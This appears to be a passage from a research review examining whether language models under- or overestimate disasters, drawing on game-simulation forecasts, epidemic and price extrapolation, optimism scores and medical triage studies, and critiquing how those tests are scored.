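Results from a second game, FreeCiv, show how large the effect can be. In FreeCiv, an open-source relative of the strategy game Civilization, five computer-controlled civilizations compete. Lee and colleagues paused eight games at turn 60 and again ran 1,000 replays of each. This time they also chose 750 mid-range questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%.

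| | Mean true probability | Models' mean forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare events, Micropolis** | 1.5% | 5% to 30% |
| **Rare events, FreeCiv** | 2% | 13% to 34% |
| **Mid-range events, FreeCiv** | 50% | 17% to 43% |

The same 24 models that overestimated the chance of FreeCiv's rare events all underestimated the chance of its mid-range ones. Their forecasts rose only slightly with the true probability, averaging 26% for events with a true probability of about 9% and 38% for those at about 91%. This looks like a general tendency to answer near 30% rather than a bias specific to disasters. On another 50 questions about events that were almost certain to happen, every model would have done better by answering 50% each time.

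A model that keeps its probabilities within a narrow range can also seem good at judging rare events. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on FreeCiv's rare events but ranked 22nd of 24 on the mid-range ones, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd. Both tended to give low probabilities whether or not the event was rare.

The clearest check is Lee and colleagues' baseline, which gives each question the average true probability of the same question in the other games, so it should not lean towards alarm or calm. On FreeCiv's rare events, the baseline averaged 17%, close to the models' average of 21%, although the true figure was 2%. Most of the models' overestimate in FreeCiv could therefore come from how the questions were chosen. In Micropolis, the baseline lost 0.124 bits on rare events, and eight models did worse.

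Grouping the questions by forecast, as Tichy recommends, would be fairer. Lee and colleagues did this for FreeCiv's mid-range questions. When models gave a probability below 10%, their forecasts averaged 4.9%, while the true probabilities averaged 43.6%. But that comparison leaves out all the rare events, for which such low forecasts were right. The Micropolis set suits this test better because every city gets the same 25 questions, regardless of the answers. The forecasts and true probabilities are public, so anyone could take all the disasters to which a model gave about 5% and check how often they happened.

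### The size of the overshoot depends on how testers ask

In the main Micropolis test, each prompt contained 50 yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues repeated part of it with eight models and different numbers of questions per prompt. The models overestimated the probability of rare events by 15 percentage points when they answered one question at a time, 10 points with four questions, and 7 points with 50. People who ask a chatbot about a possible disaster usually ask one question at a time, so the 15-point error may be the most relevant to them.

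Part of the difference came from GPT-5 Mini copying a sample answer. The instructions showed the answer format with two sample probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03. The model answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the questions asked singly, but to only 1.9% of those asked in pairs. Removing every answer of 0.65 reduced the average error on single questions from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, still well above the error on pairs. Sample probabilities in a test's instructions can therefore make a model look alarmist if they are high, and might make it look complacent if they are low.

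Lee and colleagues also requested the lowest reasoning setting wherever a model had one, and longer reasoning might change the forecasts. In FreeCiv, seven models repeated 200 of the mid-range questions at the next setting up. Five improved slightly, but all seven still gave probabilities that were too low on average.

### War, peace and wonders

FreeCiv's questions cover both disasters and pleasant or neutral events, so they provide a rough test of whether alarm itself affects models' estimates. On the mid-range questions, models gave events and thresholds, from conquered cities to new technologies, probabilities that were 21 to 26 percentage points too low on average. Their estimates showed no average bias on questions about which of two civilizations would be ahead. This pattern suggests that models tend to underestimate the chance that something will happen, whether it is good or bad.

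The errors on rare events varied widely by type:

| Rare event in FreeCiv | Questions | Average excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| **Two civilizations are formally at peace** | 20 | 0.546 |
| **Someone completes a named wonder** | 21 | 0.543 |
| **Two civilizations are at war** | 15 | 0.395 |
| **A civilization is eliminated** | 16 | 0.393 |
| **A civilization splits in a civil war** | 20 | 0.057 |

An alarm discount could produce this ordering by lowering the probabilities models give to war and collapse. Since models tend to give rare events too high a probability, this would make those forecasts more accurate. But the models may also know more about how often wars happen in the game, and the questions aren't matched for probability or for how much the report reveals.

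The figure for civil war is particularly ambiguous, because excess bits don't show the direction of an error. If the true chance is 2%, a forecaster loses about 0.06 bits by saying either 9% or 0.1%. The models might have given civil wars a slightly too high probability or almost none. Comparing the average forecast with the average q for those 20 questions would show which.

Models took bad news in the game into account. Lee and colleagues asked 400 questions a second time after revealing one fact about turns 61 to 90. In 191 cases, the fact was that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and in 90, that two civilizations had gone to war. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points, models changed their estimates in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

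They were much worse at judging how far to move their forecasts. Averaged across models, the forecasts shifted by 17 points, while the replays justified a shift of about 7. Asking again without giving them any news changed the answers by less than 3 points, so the models were reacting to the news. The errors didn't all go the same way, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. This behavior differs from normalcy bias, which would lead a person to carry on as before after hearing that a city was lost.

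### Do models expect things to stay the same?

In one setting, *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) found that models expected too much change. The opposite error, expecting the status quo to continue, could lead a model to underrate disasters. The study gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, information about American households from six surveys and asked them to predict the households' later answers. Five tasks concerned probabilities that people had stated, such as their chance of losing a job or moving house. On the four of these that involved no change of policy or circumstances, people repeated their previous answers exactly in 26.9% of cases. The models predicted too much change on these tasks, and none of them did better than a rule that always repeated the last answer.

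This is only indirect evidence about disasters. The models predicted what people would say about losing a job, not whether they would lose it, and someone who writes "10%" in two surveys may do so out of habit. But most models also beat the no-change rule at predicting amounts, such as spending, and categories, such as whether a person would be employed. That would be hard for a model that predicted everything would stay the same. Huang and colleagues found that models' predictions were too high on some tasks and too low on others.

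Evidence from science may point the other way. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about research published between January 2024 and March 2026. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen after their knowledge cutoffs, the models scored close to 50%, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the models' scores are corrected for any lean towards "yes" or "no".

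A simple lean towards "no" can't explain all the errors. In one pair of questions, GPT-5.4 predicted that a particular finding about opioid drugs wouldn't appear by December 2025, partly because such a new and narrow result had a low base rate, but it did appear. When asked about an altered, false version of the finding, the model answered "yes".

All six models also expected advances to arrive later than they did, by averages of 5 to 36 months. GPT-5.4's average error was 9.5 months, and it predicted the opioid finding for November 2029. But the forecaster's dilemma applies here too, because every date question concerned an advance published by March 2026. A sensible forecaster would have expected some of them to take until 2028 or never to arrive, and this test would count all those forecasts as too late. Most scientific advances are welcome, so even a real tendency to expect them late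 would be a bias against change, not against alarming claims.

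## Do models foresee the size of epidemics and financial crises already under way?

Once an outbreak or a price boom has begun, a forecaster mainly has to judge how big it will get and when it will stop. Two 2026 papers tested language models on the same historical measles epidemics, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the more capable models scored worse because they expected too much growth. In the other, every model's upper estimates were too low.

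### Scoring a forecast of size

Testers ask for a quantile forecast of measles cases in March because a single probability can't describe how many to expect. The forecast gives case counts and the probability that the actual count will be at or below each one. For example, a 90th percentile of 1,000 means a 90% chance of at most 1,000 cases.

Pinball loss scores one such value. If the forecast is q, the outcome is y and the percentile is τ (0.9 for the 90th), then

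pinball loss = τ(y − q) if y is above q, or (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At the 90th percentile, the penalty for each case too few is nine times the penalty for each case too many. A forecaster therefore minimizes expected loss by naming a value that the outcome will exceed one time in ten.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole forecast. It takes the Brier score for the question "Will there be more than z cases?" and adds it up over every possible z:

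CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of at most z cases, y is the actual number of cases, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two forecasters both see a 50% chance of 200 cases. The first gives the other 50% to 1,000 cases and the second gives it to 3,000. There turn out to be 200 cases:

| | 200 or 1,000 | 200 or 3,000 |
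|---|---|---|
| **Brier score for "More than 500 cases?"** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Pinball loss at the 90th percentile** | 80 | 280 |
| **CRPS** | 200 | 700 |

The question about 500 cases doesn't distinguish the two forecasters, but the second gets a worse CRPS because its guess was much higher. If 3,000 cases had occurred, the second would have scored much better than the first, 700 against 2,200 (lower is better).

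### When growth breaks

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave 29 models the start of a growing series as bare numbers and asked for five percentiles of its later values. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers compared each model's average CRPS with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index using a rank correlation, where +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better and −1 that they always forecast worse.

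The cleanest test used 50 simulated epidemics in populations of 100,000 to a million. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention between day 70 and day 149 cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models were given data from the first 60 days and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between model capability and forecasting performance was −0.62, so more capable models tended to do worse.

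In a control where the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. (The paper's figures for this control vary, and one passage calls the correlation null, but it is never negative.) A crash therefore puts capable models at a disadvantage only if the growth before it is accelerating.

Much of this is due to how quickly exponential growth compounds. If infections grow by 20% a day, 210 more days of unbroken growth multiply them by about 4 × 10¹⁶. A weak model that misses the exponential pattern will guess a modest number, and its error will be modest too. A stronger model that extends the pattern can forecast more infections than there are people on Earth. In the FreeCiv strategy game, where Merrill and colleagues first noticed the effect, the more capable models raised their upper estimates but hardly changed their lower ones.

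They found the same relationship in four sets of real data:

| Series | Data | Forecast for | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19 cases** | 60 countries, 60 days of history | 30 to 210 days ahead | −0.54 (−0.78 to −0.19) |
| **House prices** | 19 US metropolitan areas, up to December 2005 | 36 months ahead | −0.67 (−0.82 to −0.40) |
| **Hyperinflation** | 12 episodes in 10 countries | 12 to 48 months ahead | −0.59 (−0.82 to −0.25) |
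| **Measles cases** | 1,339 state-seasons, 1928 to 1962 | 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.03) |

For the first three, Merrill and colleagues deliberately picked series in which growth later broke, so the forecaster's dilemma applies again. They acknowledge that these results can't show how often models would fail this way in practice.

The measles data are a fairer sample because they include every state-season before the vaccine with enough data and a peak of at least 50 weekly cases. A state-season is one state's measles cases from July to the following June. More capable models forecast better than less capable ones two weeks ahead (+0.64), but this advantage disappeared at about eight weeks ahead, and they did worse from 12 weeks ahead onward.

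This result is less secure than the others. The correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 without three Mistral models, which had some of the best scores, and a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. The pattern did not appear for influenza, probably because flu epidemics overshoot much less.

### Telling the model what the numbers are

It is odd to ask about an epidemic using numbers alone, without saying what they count. Anyone who knows that a series counts infections also knows that the growth must stop, if only because the virus will run out of people to infect. A vague caution that the current trend "may or may not continue" didn't help for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, but it helped somewhat for house prices.

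Naming the subject had very uneven effects. When the prompt gave the country and starting date of each COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. It rose by almost as much for house prices, by 0.36 for measles and by 0.24 for the simulated epidemics. It didn't change for hyperinflation.

Memory could account for some of the improvement. All the models were trained on text about the pandemic and the 2008 crash, so they may have recalled the outcome when given a country and a date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, discussed earlier, found that models can't reliably set such knowledge aside. A vaguer label for the measles series, which identified the numbers only as data on a communicable disease, makes recall harder, but it still raised the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

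The models forecast hyperinflation poorly even though they recognised it. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to each country's economy in the period shown, 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the inflationary crisis. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them. It still extrapolated the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

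The difference may arise because the labels carry different information. "COVID-19" suggests waves that rise and fall, while "hyperinflation" describes prices rising out of control, so the second label may seem to confirm the trend. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts a price rise seven million times worse than the real one is not understating the disaster.

### Model size and post-training

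Models from different companies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what makes the capable ones overshoot, so Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These were a base model and a post-trained model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave all four a plain list of numbers and let them continue it ten times for each of 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series. The average CRPS at 210 days, without the most extreme scores at either end, was:

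| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Epidemics, 70 billion** | 3,100 | 1.1 million |
| **Epidemics, 405 billion** | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| **Straight lines, 70 billion** | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| **Straight lines, 405 billion** | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them wildly inaccurate. But forecasts for a typical epidemic worsened less than the averages suggest. For the smaller model, post-training raised the median score only from 190 to 230, and most of the worsening came from the 41% of series whose scores became at least ten times worse. For the larger model, the median rose from 680 to 23,000, and 63% of the series got at least ten times worse. At 16 days ahead, the base and post-trained versions scored about the same.

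Human feedback can't be singled out as the cause, because Meta's post-training also includes instruction-following and safety work, and Meta hasn't released the intermediate versions that could separate their effects. Continuing a bare list of numbers is also an unnatural task for a model trained to hold conversations.

Still, post-training pushed forecasts of infections far too high in this comparison, which complicates the idea that it makes models soothing. But the models had no way to identify the numbers as infections, so the test doesn't show how post-training affects a forecast that the model recognises as frightening.

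### Why the measles forecasts were also too low

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues, whose team includes the earlier paper's three authors, published a different analysis of the same 1,339 measles seasons. They counted how often the real number of cases was above the 75th percentile of a model's forecast. For a well-calibrated forecaster, this should happen at most 25% of the time. All 28 models exceeded 25%, and their average was 60.4% at two weeks, 85.0% at 12 weeks and 82.3% at 20 weeks.

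How can capable models expect too much growth if nearly everyone expected too little? The two papers agree on the facts to a surprising degree. An appendix by Merrill and colleagues reports how often outcomes fell below the models' 50th and 90th percentiles 16 weeks ahead. These figures fit neatly around the later one:

| Estimate | Outcomes that should be above it | Outcomes that were above it |
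|---|---|---|
| **50th percentile** | 50% | 90% |
| **75th percentile** | 25% | 85% |
| **90th percentile** | 10% | 79% |

In the earlier paper's data, the forecasts were far too low on average, though its headline is about which models scored worse than others. More capable models gave higher upper estimates and were better calibrated as a result. The rank correlation between a model's capability and the share of outcomes below its 90th percentile was +0.54.

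They nevertheless had worse average scores because CRPS depends on the size of a miss, while the 75th-percentile check records only whether there was one. Suppose ten seasons each reach 1,000 cases a week. One model's 90th-percentile estimate is 600 every time. All ten outcomes exceed it, and the average pinball loss is 360. A second model's estimate is 1,100 eight times, 600 once and a million once. Nine of the ten outcomes fall below its estimates, the right share for a 90th percentile, but its average loss is about 10,000.

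The Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while five of the 28 models averaged over 100,000 at 20 weeks. Those five averages must come from forecasts that were far too high, perhaps only a few of them. A forecast that is too low can't have a CRPS larger than the number of cases that occurred, which is the score for a firm prediction of zero, and no state reported anywhere near 100,000 cases in a week.

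Merrill and colleagues explain the losses differently. They argue that higher upper estimates improve scores in severe seasons but worsen them more in the routine seasons that make up most of the data. This explanation does not fit the table well. If only 21% of outcomes were below the average model's 90th percentile, overshoots were uncommon. At that percentile, the average overshoot would have to be about 34 times the average shortfall for the two to add equally to the total penalty (0.79 × 0.9 divided by 0.21 × 0.1). The figures therefore fit a few enormous overshoots better than many moderate ones.

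The papers' findings on calibration can be reconciled, but it is still unclear whether more capable models are worse at forecasting a typical season. Ranking the models by median loss instead of average loss would help answer this. Lee and colleagues have released the measles forecasts and scores, so anyone could compute that ranking.

The selection of outbreaks also makes the forecasts look lower than they were. Lee and colleagues point out that the test kept only sufficiently large outbreaks and used the complete season to place each forecast before the peak. A forecaster at the time would have had to allow for the possibility that the outbreak would stay small or had already peaked. A fairer test would use forecasts made on the same date every year, regardless of what happened next.

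Comparing labeled and unlabeled series bears more directly on alarm. When the prompt identified a series as measles, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 91.8% of the time at 20 weeks, compared with 85.5% for the same series without a label. The label evidently lowered upper estimates that were already too low. This would also explain why labels improved the more capable models' CRPS, since fewer estimates would be absurdly high.

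An alarm discount could have this effect, because the label identifies the numbers as counts of sick children. But the label also implies that growth will end, and a model may associate measles with the small outbreaks of the vaccine era. The comparison used only 84 to 247 series per model, and Lee and colleagues caution that it doesn't measure the label's effect on the whole set. A tester could separate these explanations by labeling the same numbers as something harmless that follows a similar course, such as weekly sales of a briefly fashionable toy.

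### Epidemics in a population of known size

Capable models do better when the prompt contains the facts that limit an epidemic. Lee and colleagues used a program called Starsim to simulate four outbreaks, each among 5,000 people. They gave the models a report listing the disease's parameters, the infections so far and the number of people infectious on day 20. The models then forecast new infections by day 40 and day 60.

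This time more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.75 between capability and accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast error (CRPS) exceeded that of a perfect forecast by about 80 people at day 40 and 65 at day 60, compared with about 1,130 and 930 for Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model. Seven of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic calculation based on the same report. More capable models still did better when the prompt added that some people would be vaccinated on day 21.

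Four small simulated outbreaks are limited evidence about real ones, where nobody knows the parameters exactly. But the contrast with the unlabeled series suggests that capable models can predict an epidemic's final size if they know what they are forecasting and how many people could be infected.

In FreeCiv, too, a later test did not reproduce the inverse pattern. Merrill and colleagues had found that more capable models forecast worse, with correlations of −0.36 at 150 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210. Lee and colleagues, using newer models and different questions, found that more capable models forecast amounts better at every horizon, including 150 turns, with an overall correlation of +0.59. Whether stronger models extrapolate more dangerously may therefore depend heavily on the series and on how the tester asks the question.

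### What this means for an early warning

A model's forecast early in an outbreak could mislead a health official in two ways. Its worst case may be far too low, as it was for most measles seasons, or occasionally impossibly high. The official can easily catch an impossible number by comparing it with the population, but a worst case that is too low is more dangerous because a forecast of 600 cases looks reasonable until the count reaches 1,000.

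It may be safer to ask whether cases will exceed a specific level, such as the number that would fill the local hospitals. Merrill and colleagues turned the measles forecasts into answers to such yes-or-no questions. At 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine levels tested, including the one that only a tenth of the outcomes exceeded. But a model can score better than others and still give poor probabilities, and the low percentiles imply that the average model gave severe outcomes too low a probability.

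The same habit of extending trends makes a model look complacent about house prices and alarmist about epidemics. A model that extends a housing boom gives too little probability to a crash, while one that extends an epidemic's growth gives too much probability to a catastrophe.

In the housing test, the models were given 60 months of rising numbers, with no label and no warning that prices might fall. Those that missed the crash didn't predict a break in the trend, but they had no alarming claim to reject. To find out whether they also give such claims too little credence, a tester could add a forecast from an analyst with a stated track record. The analyst would predict prices 20% below the trend in one conversation and 20% above it in another. If the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and the model's forecast moved less towards the lower prices, that would be evidence that it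 gives alarming claims too little credence.

Models can badly miss a collapse even when the report names what is growing. In an earlier version of the FreeCiv test, which Lee and colleagues released in June 2026, models forecast how much gold each civilization would have. By 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half the outcomes were below the models' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have been. Treasuries in these games usually fell more than 40% from their peak. The models' estimates were too high for treasuries and too low for measles, so neither optimism nor pessimism describes their errors in general.

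### Warnings drawn from news and posts

Real early warnings usually come from text, such as a doctor's report or a story about a troubled bank, and there is much less evidence on how well models handle these. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses evidence about infectious diseases and conventional forecasting models supply numbers. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, a parasitic intestinal infection, the system detected a rise in cases before the official outbreak notice, while the other methods' figures mostly stayed near the pre-outbreak level.

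That is encouraging, but the case study covers only one outbreak, which did happen, and it doesn't count false alarms. It also doesn't separate the language model's contribution from that of the conventional models.

A model tested on a past financial crisis may already have read what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak, whose shares soared.

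The effect can be large enough to matter. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on text up to a given year, and uses them to trade shares based on news headlines. The average return rose from 0.283% to 0.330%, an increase of about a sixth, when a model's training text extended past the headlines.

*Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026) uses news articles to estimate how much one bank's distress would endanger the whole financial system. If the model that processes the articles was trained on text about the failures of 2008, it may treat banks that later got into trouble as similar, even in stories from calmer years. The researchers couldn't find a suitable model trained only on earlier text, so they hid the names of the eight banks they studied. This changed the risk estimates by roughly 12% to 14%. Hiding names only partly solves the problem, because a model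 may still recognise a bank from the details of the story.

No published test seems to have given a language model only pre-crisis text about banks and counted both the failures it warned of and its false alarms. The closest study that reports both figures is about meme stocks, shares that became very popular on social media in early 2021. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (Kilian and Kleffmann, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate Reddit posts and comments for mood, sarcasm, relevance and enthusiasm for buying.

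They combined the ratings into a daily index and counted a warning whenever it reached the top 5% of its values over the previous 30 trading days. They then checked whether the share price jumped the next day, using a similar threshold. Precision is the share of warnings that a jump followed, and recall is the share of jumps that a warning preceded. The numbers of warnings, and of jumps that the same number of random warnings would catch, follow from the published figures:

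| | Warnings | Jumps | Jumps caught | Expected by chance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AMC** | 40 | 33 | 8 | 3.3 | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| **GameStop** | 32 | 31 | 3 | 2.4 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| **Nokia** | 136 | 23 | 12 | 8.6 | 8.8% | 52.2% |

Recall means little on its own. For Nokia, the index caught over half the jumps, but it gave a warning on 37% of all trading days, so equally frequent random warnings would have caught more than a third of the jumps. The index did much better than chance only for AMC.

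Even that result is weak evidence about whether models foresee disasters. The events were sharp price rises, which most shareholders welcome, and Gemini only rated posts, while a formula turned the ratings into forecasts. Kilian and Kleffmann also grouped posts by calendar day, so some "warnings" include posts written after the market had closed, when the period for the next day's return had already begun.

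## Do models rate bad outcomes as less likely than good ones?

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) looked for optimism in language models by asking them for the probability of an outcome and of its opposite, a method Pratt and colleagues had used with PaLM 2 for a different purpose. They wrote 60 scenarios about everyday life, study, business, work projects, public policy and healthy habits, and asked two separate questions about each. For example, in a scenario where a neighbourhood clothing shop is thinking of selling online, they asked how likely the online channel is to become profitable and how likely it is not to.

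### A score for optimism

The score for each pair of answers, in percentage points, is

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. In an example from the paper's abstract, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which leaves 15 points missing from 100%. The Skew is 70 − (100 − 15), or −15, so these answers count as pessimistic, though most people would probably call them optimistic.

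Of the 16 models tested, 14 had a positive average, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. In the two models Cho and Koshiyama checked, changing whether the scenario was about a stranger, a friend or "you" made a difference of less than 2 points, whereas people tend to be especially optimistic about themselves.

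When a scenario stated a base rate, such as a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants, the models repeated it and Skew was zero. The models can therefore subtract from 100, and the imbalance appears only when they have to estimate a probability. But these 15 scenarios were about matters such as dice, cards and admissions, so they don't show whether a model would repeat an official 25% chance of a dam failing as reliably.

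### Why an "optimistic" model need not underrate harm

The formula can be rearranged:

Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

Skew shows only whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100, so swapping the good and bad outcomes doesn't change the score. A startup given a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure also gets −15.

In another scenario, a student is preparing for an exam that 60% of such students pass. If a model answers 90% for passing and 10% for failing, it underrates failure by 30 points, but its Skew is zero. If it answers 60% and 50%, it overrates failure by 10 points, but its Skew is +10, so it counts as optimistic. PaLM 2 gave events an average probability of 25% and their opposites 60%, so it would score −15 and count as pessimistic even if none of those events was good or bad.

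Cho and Koshiyama published both halves of the score for six models, so readers can see what produces it. The last column below averages P(bad) with 100 − P(good). If a model adds the same amount to the probability of whatever outcome a question mentions, averaging cancels that amount out.

| | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | Bad outcome, averaged over both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 57% | 56% | +13.1 | 49% |
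| **GPT-5.4** | 54% | 56% | +9.7 | 51% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 50% | 56% | +6.1 | 53% |
| **Gemini Flash 3** | 54% | 51% | +5.0 | 49% |
| **Gemini Pro 3.1** | 48% | 56% | +3.8 | 54% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 43% | 49% | −7.7 | 53% |

Cho and Koshiyama point out that GPT-5.4-mini has a high Skew because it gives high probabilities to both outcomes. Four of the six models give bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones, and three of those four count as optimistic. Averaged over the two questions, Sonnet and Haiku give bad outcomes the same probability, although Sonnet counts as pessimistic and Haiku as optimistic.

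The averages in the last column are all within about 5 points of one another, but the models could still share a bias. The scenarios are invented, so nobody knows how often their bad outcomes would happen. If the right average were 65%, all six models would be underestimating how likely the bad outcomes are. The harms are also mild. The worst outcome in most scenarios is a failed exam or an unprofitable product, and the health scenarios are about habits such as exercise and drinking less soda.

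Cho and Koshiyama also had seven models rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they recommended acting and not acting in ten of the scenarios, and how important the opportunities and risks were. For recommendations, Skew was negative for six of the seven models, reaching −70 for Llama 3.3 70B. For importance, it was positive for all seven, from +16 to +42. A positive Skew means only that the two ratings add up to more than 100, which is reasonable if both the opportunities and the risks are important, so it doesn't support Cho and Koshiyama's conclusion that models consider opportunities more significant than risks. Likewise, a negative Skew for recommendations means that the model was lukewarm about acting, about not acting, or about both.

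### Base models and their post-trained versions

To find out whether post-training affects Skew, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the assistants their developers had made from them:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | +16.1 | −0.1 |
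| **Llama-3.2-1B** | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| **Gemma-2-2b** | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| **Mistral-Small-24B** | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Skew was lower in the post-trained version than in the base version for all five Qwen models, and higher for all four Llama models. The two versions of each model share the same design and initial training, so post-training is the likely cause, and its effect evidently depends on how each developer does it. Some of the base scores are uncertain because only about 60% of the answers from the two Llama 3.1 base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model were usable.

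Cho and Koshiyama interpret these shifts as changes in optimism, but a safer reading is that post-training changes how high a number a model gives for anything it is asked about. After post-training, Gemma's two answers added up to 136 on average, up from about 83. That is a large error, but it could come from overestimating the chance of success, of failure or of both. Post-training also doesn't reliably make the answers more consistent. It moved Skew closer to zero in five of the 11 pairs and further away in six.

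### Sorting emergencies from minor complaints

Medical triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care, and testers can compare a model's answer with the one doctors chose. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the doctors did, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care. A model that discounts danger should under-triage more.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race. It under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. Its errors at both ends of the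 scale were therefore towards the middle. If it simply rated bad outcomes as less likely, all its errors would be towards less urgent care.

The emergency figure also comes from only four written cases, covering asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including strokes and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of 128.

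Its explanations of the asthma case do resemble normalcy bias. It identified a rise in carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then played this down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In some versions of the cases, family or friends made light of the symptoms. Where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency, these comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. But only 21 of all 40 changes, with and without such comments, were towards less urgent care.

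Even the under-triage of these four cases depends on the question format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each case to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to choose a lettered option, as in the original test. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models got the same messages but had to choose a letter.

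All of the free answers that counted as under-triage recommended prompt care. For one version of the diabetes case, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. This advice takes the danger into account. The doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

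A missed emergency can result from a low probability or from a high bar for acting on it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two by asking models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care in one conversation and for a yes-or-no decision in another. They used the same cases as Ramaswamy and colleagues. In theory, a patient should go to the emergency department if

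probability of an emergency > cost of an unnecessary visit / (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the bar is 1/11, or about 9%.

The models gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Their decisions implied that they treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary referral, although how much worse varied widely. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals. Much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage could therefore come from a high threshold for referral, but not all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies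 than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals.

A model could rank the cases well and still have an alarm discount, because halving the probability of every emergency would leave the ranking unchanged. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. They released the probabilities alongside the doctors' answers, so anyone can check whether each model's probabilities are too low or too high. But the check would be weak for clear emergencies, because all 64 clear emergencies are versions of the same four cases.

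Psychiatric cases provide the clearest evidence against a general tendency to play down danger. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 cases, with 28 at each of four levels of urgency, so they had as many chances to understate urgency as to overstate it. Of the 786 errors, 763 overstated it. The chatbots rated 5.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 54% of routine cases as more urgent. They still overstated urgency far more often than they understated it in a version of the test that didn't mention triage and asked only for a one-sentence recommendation.

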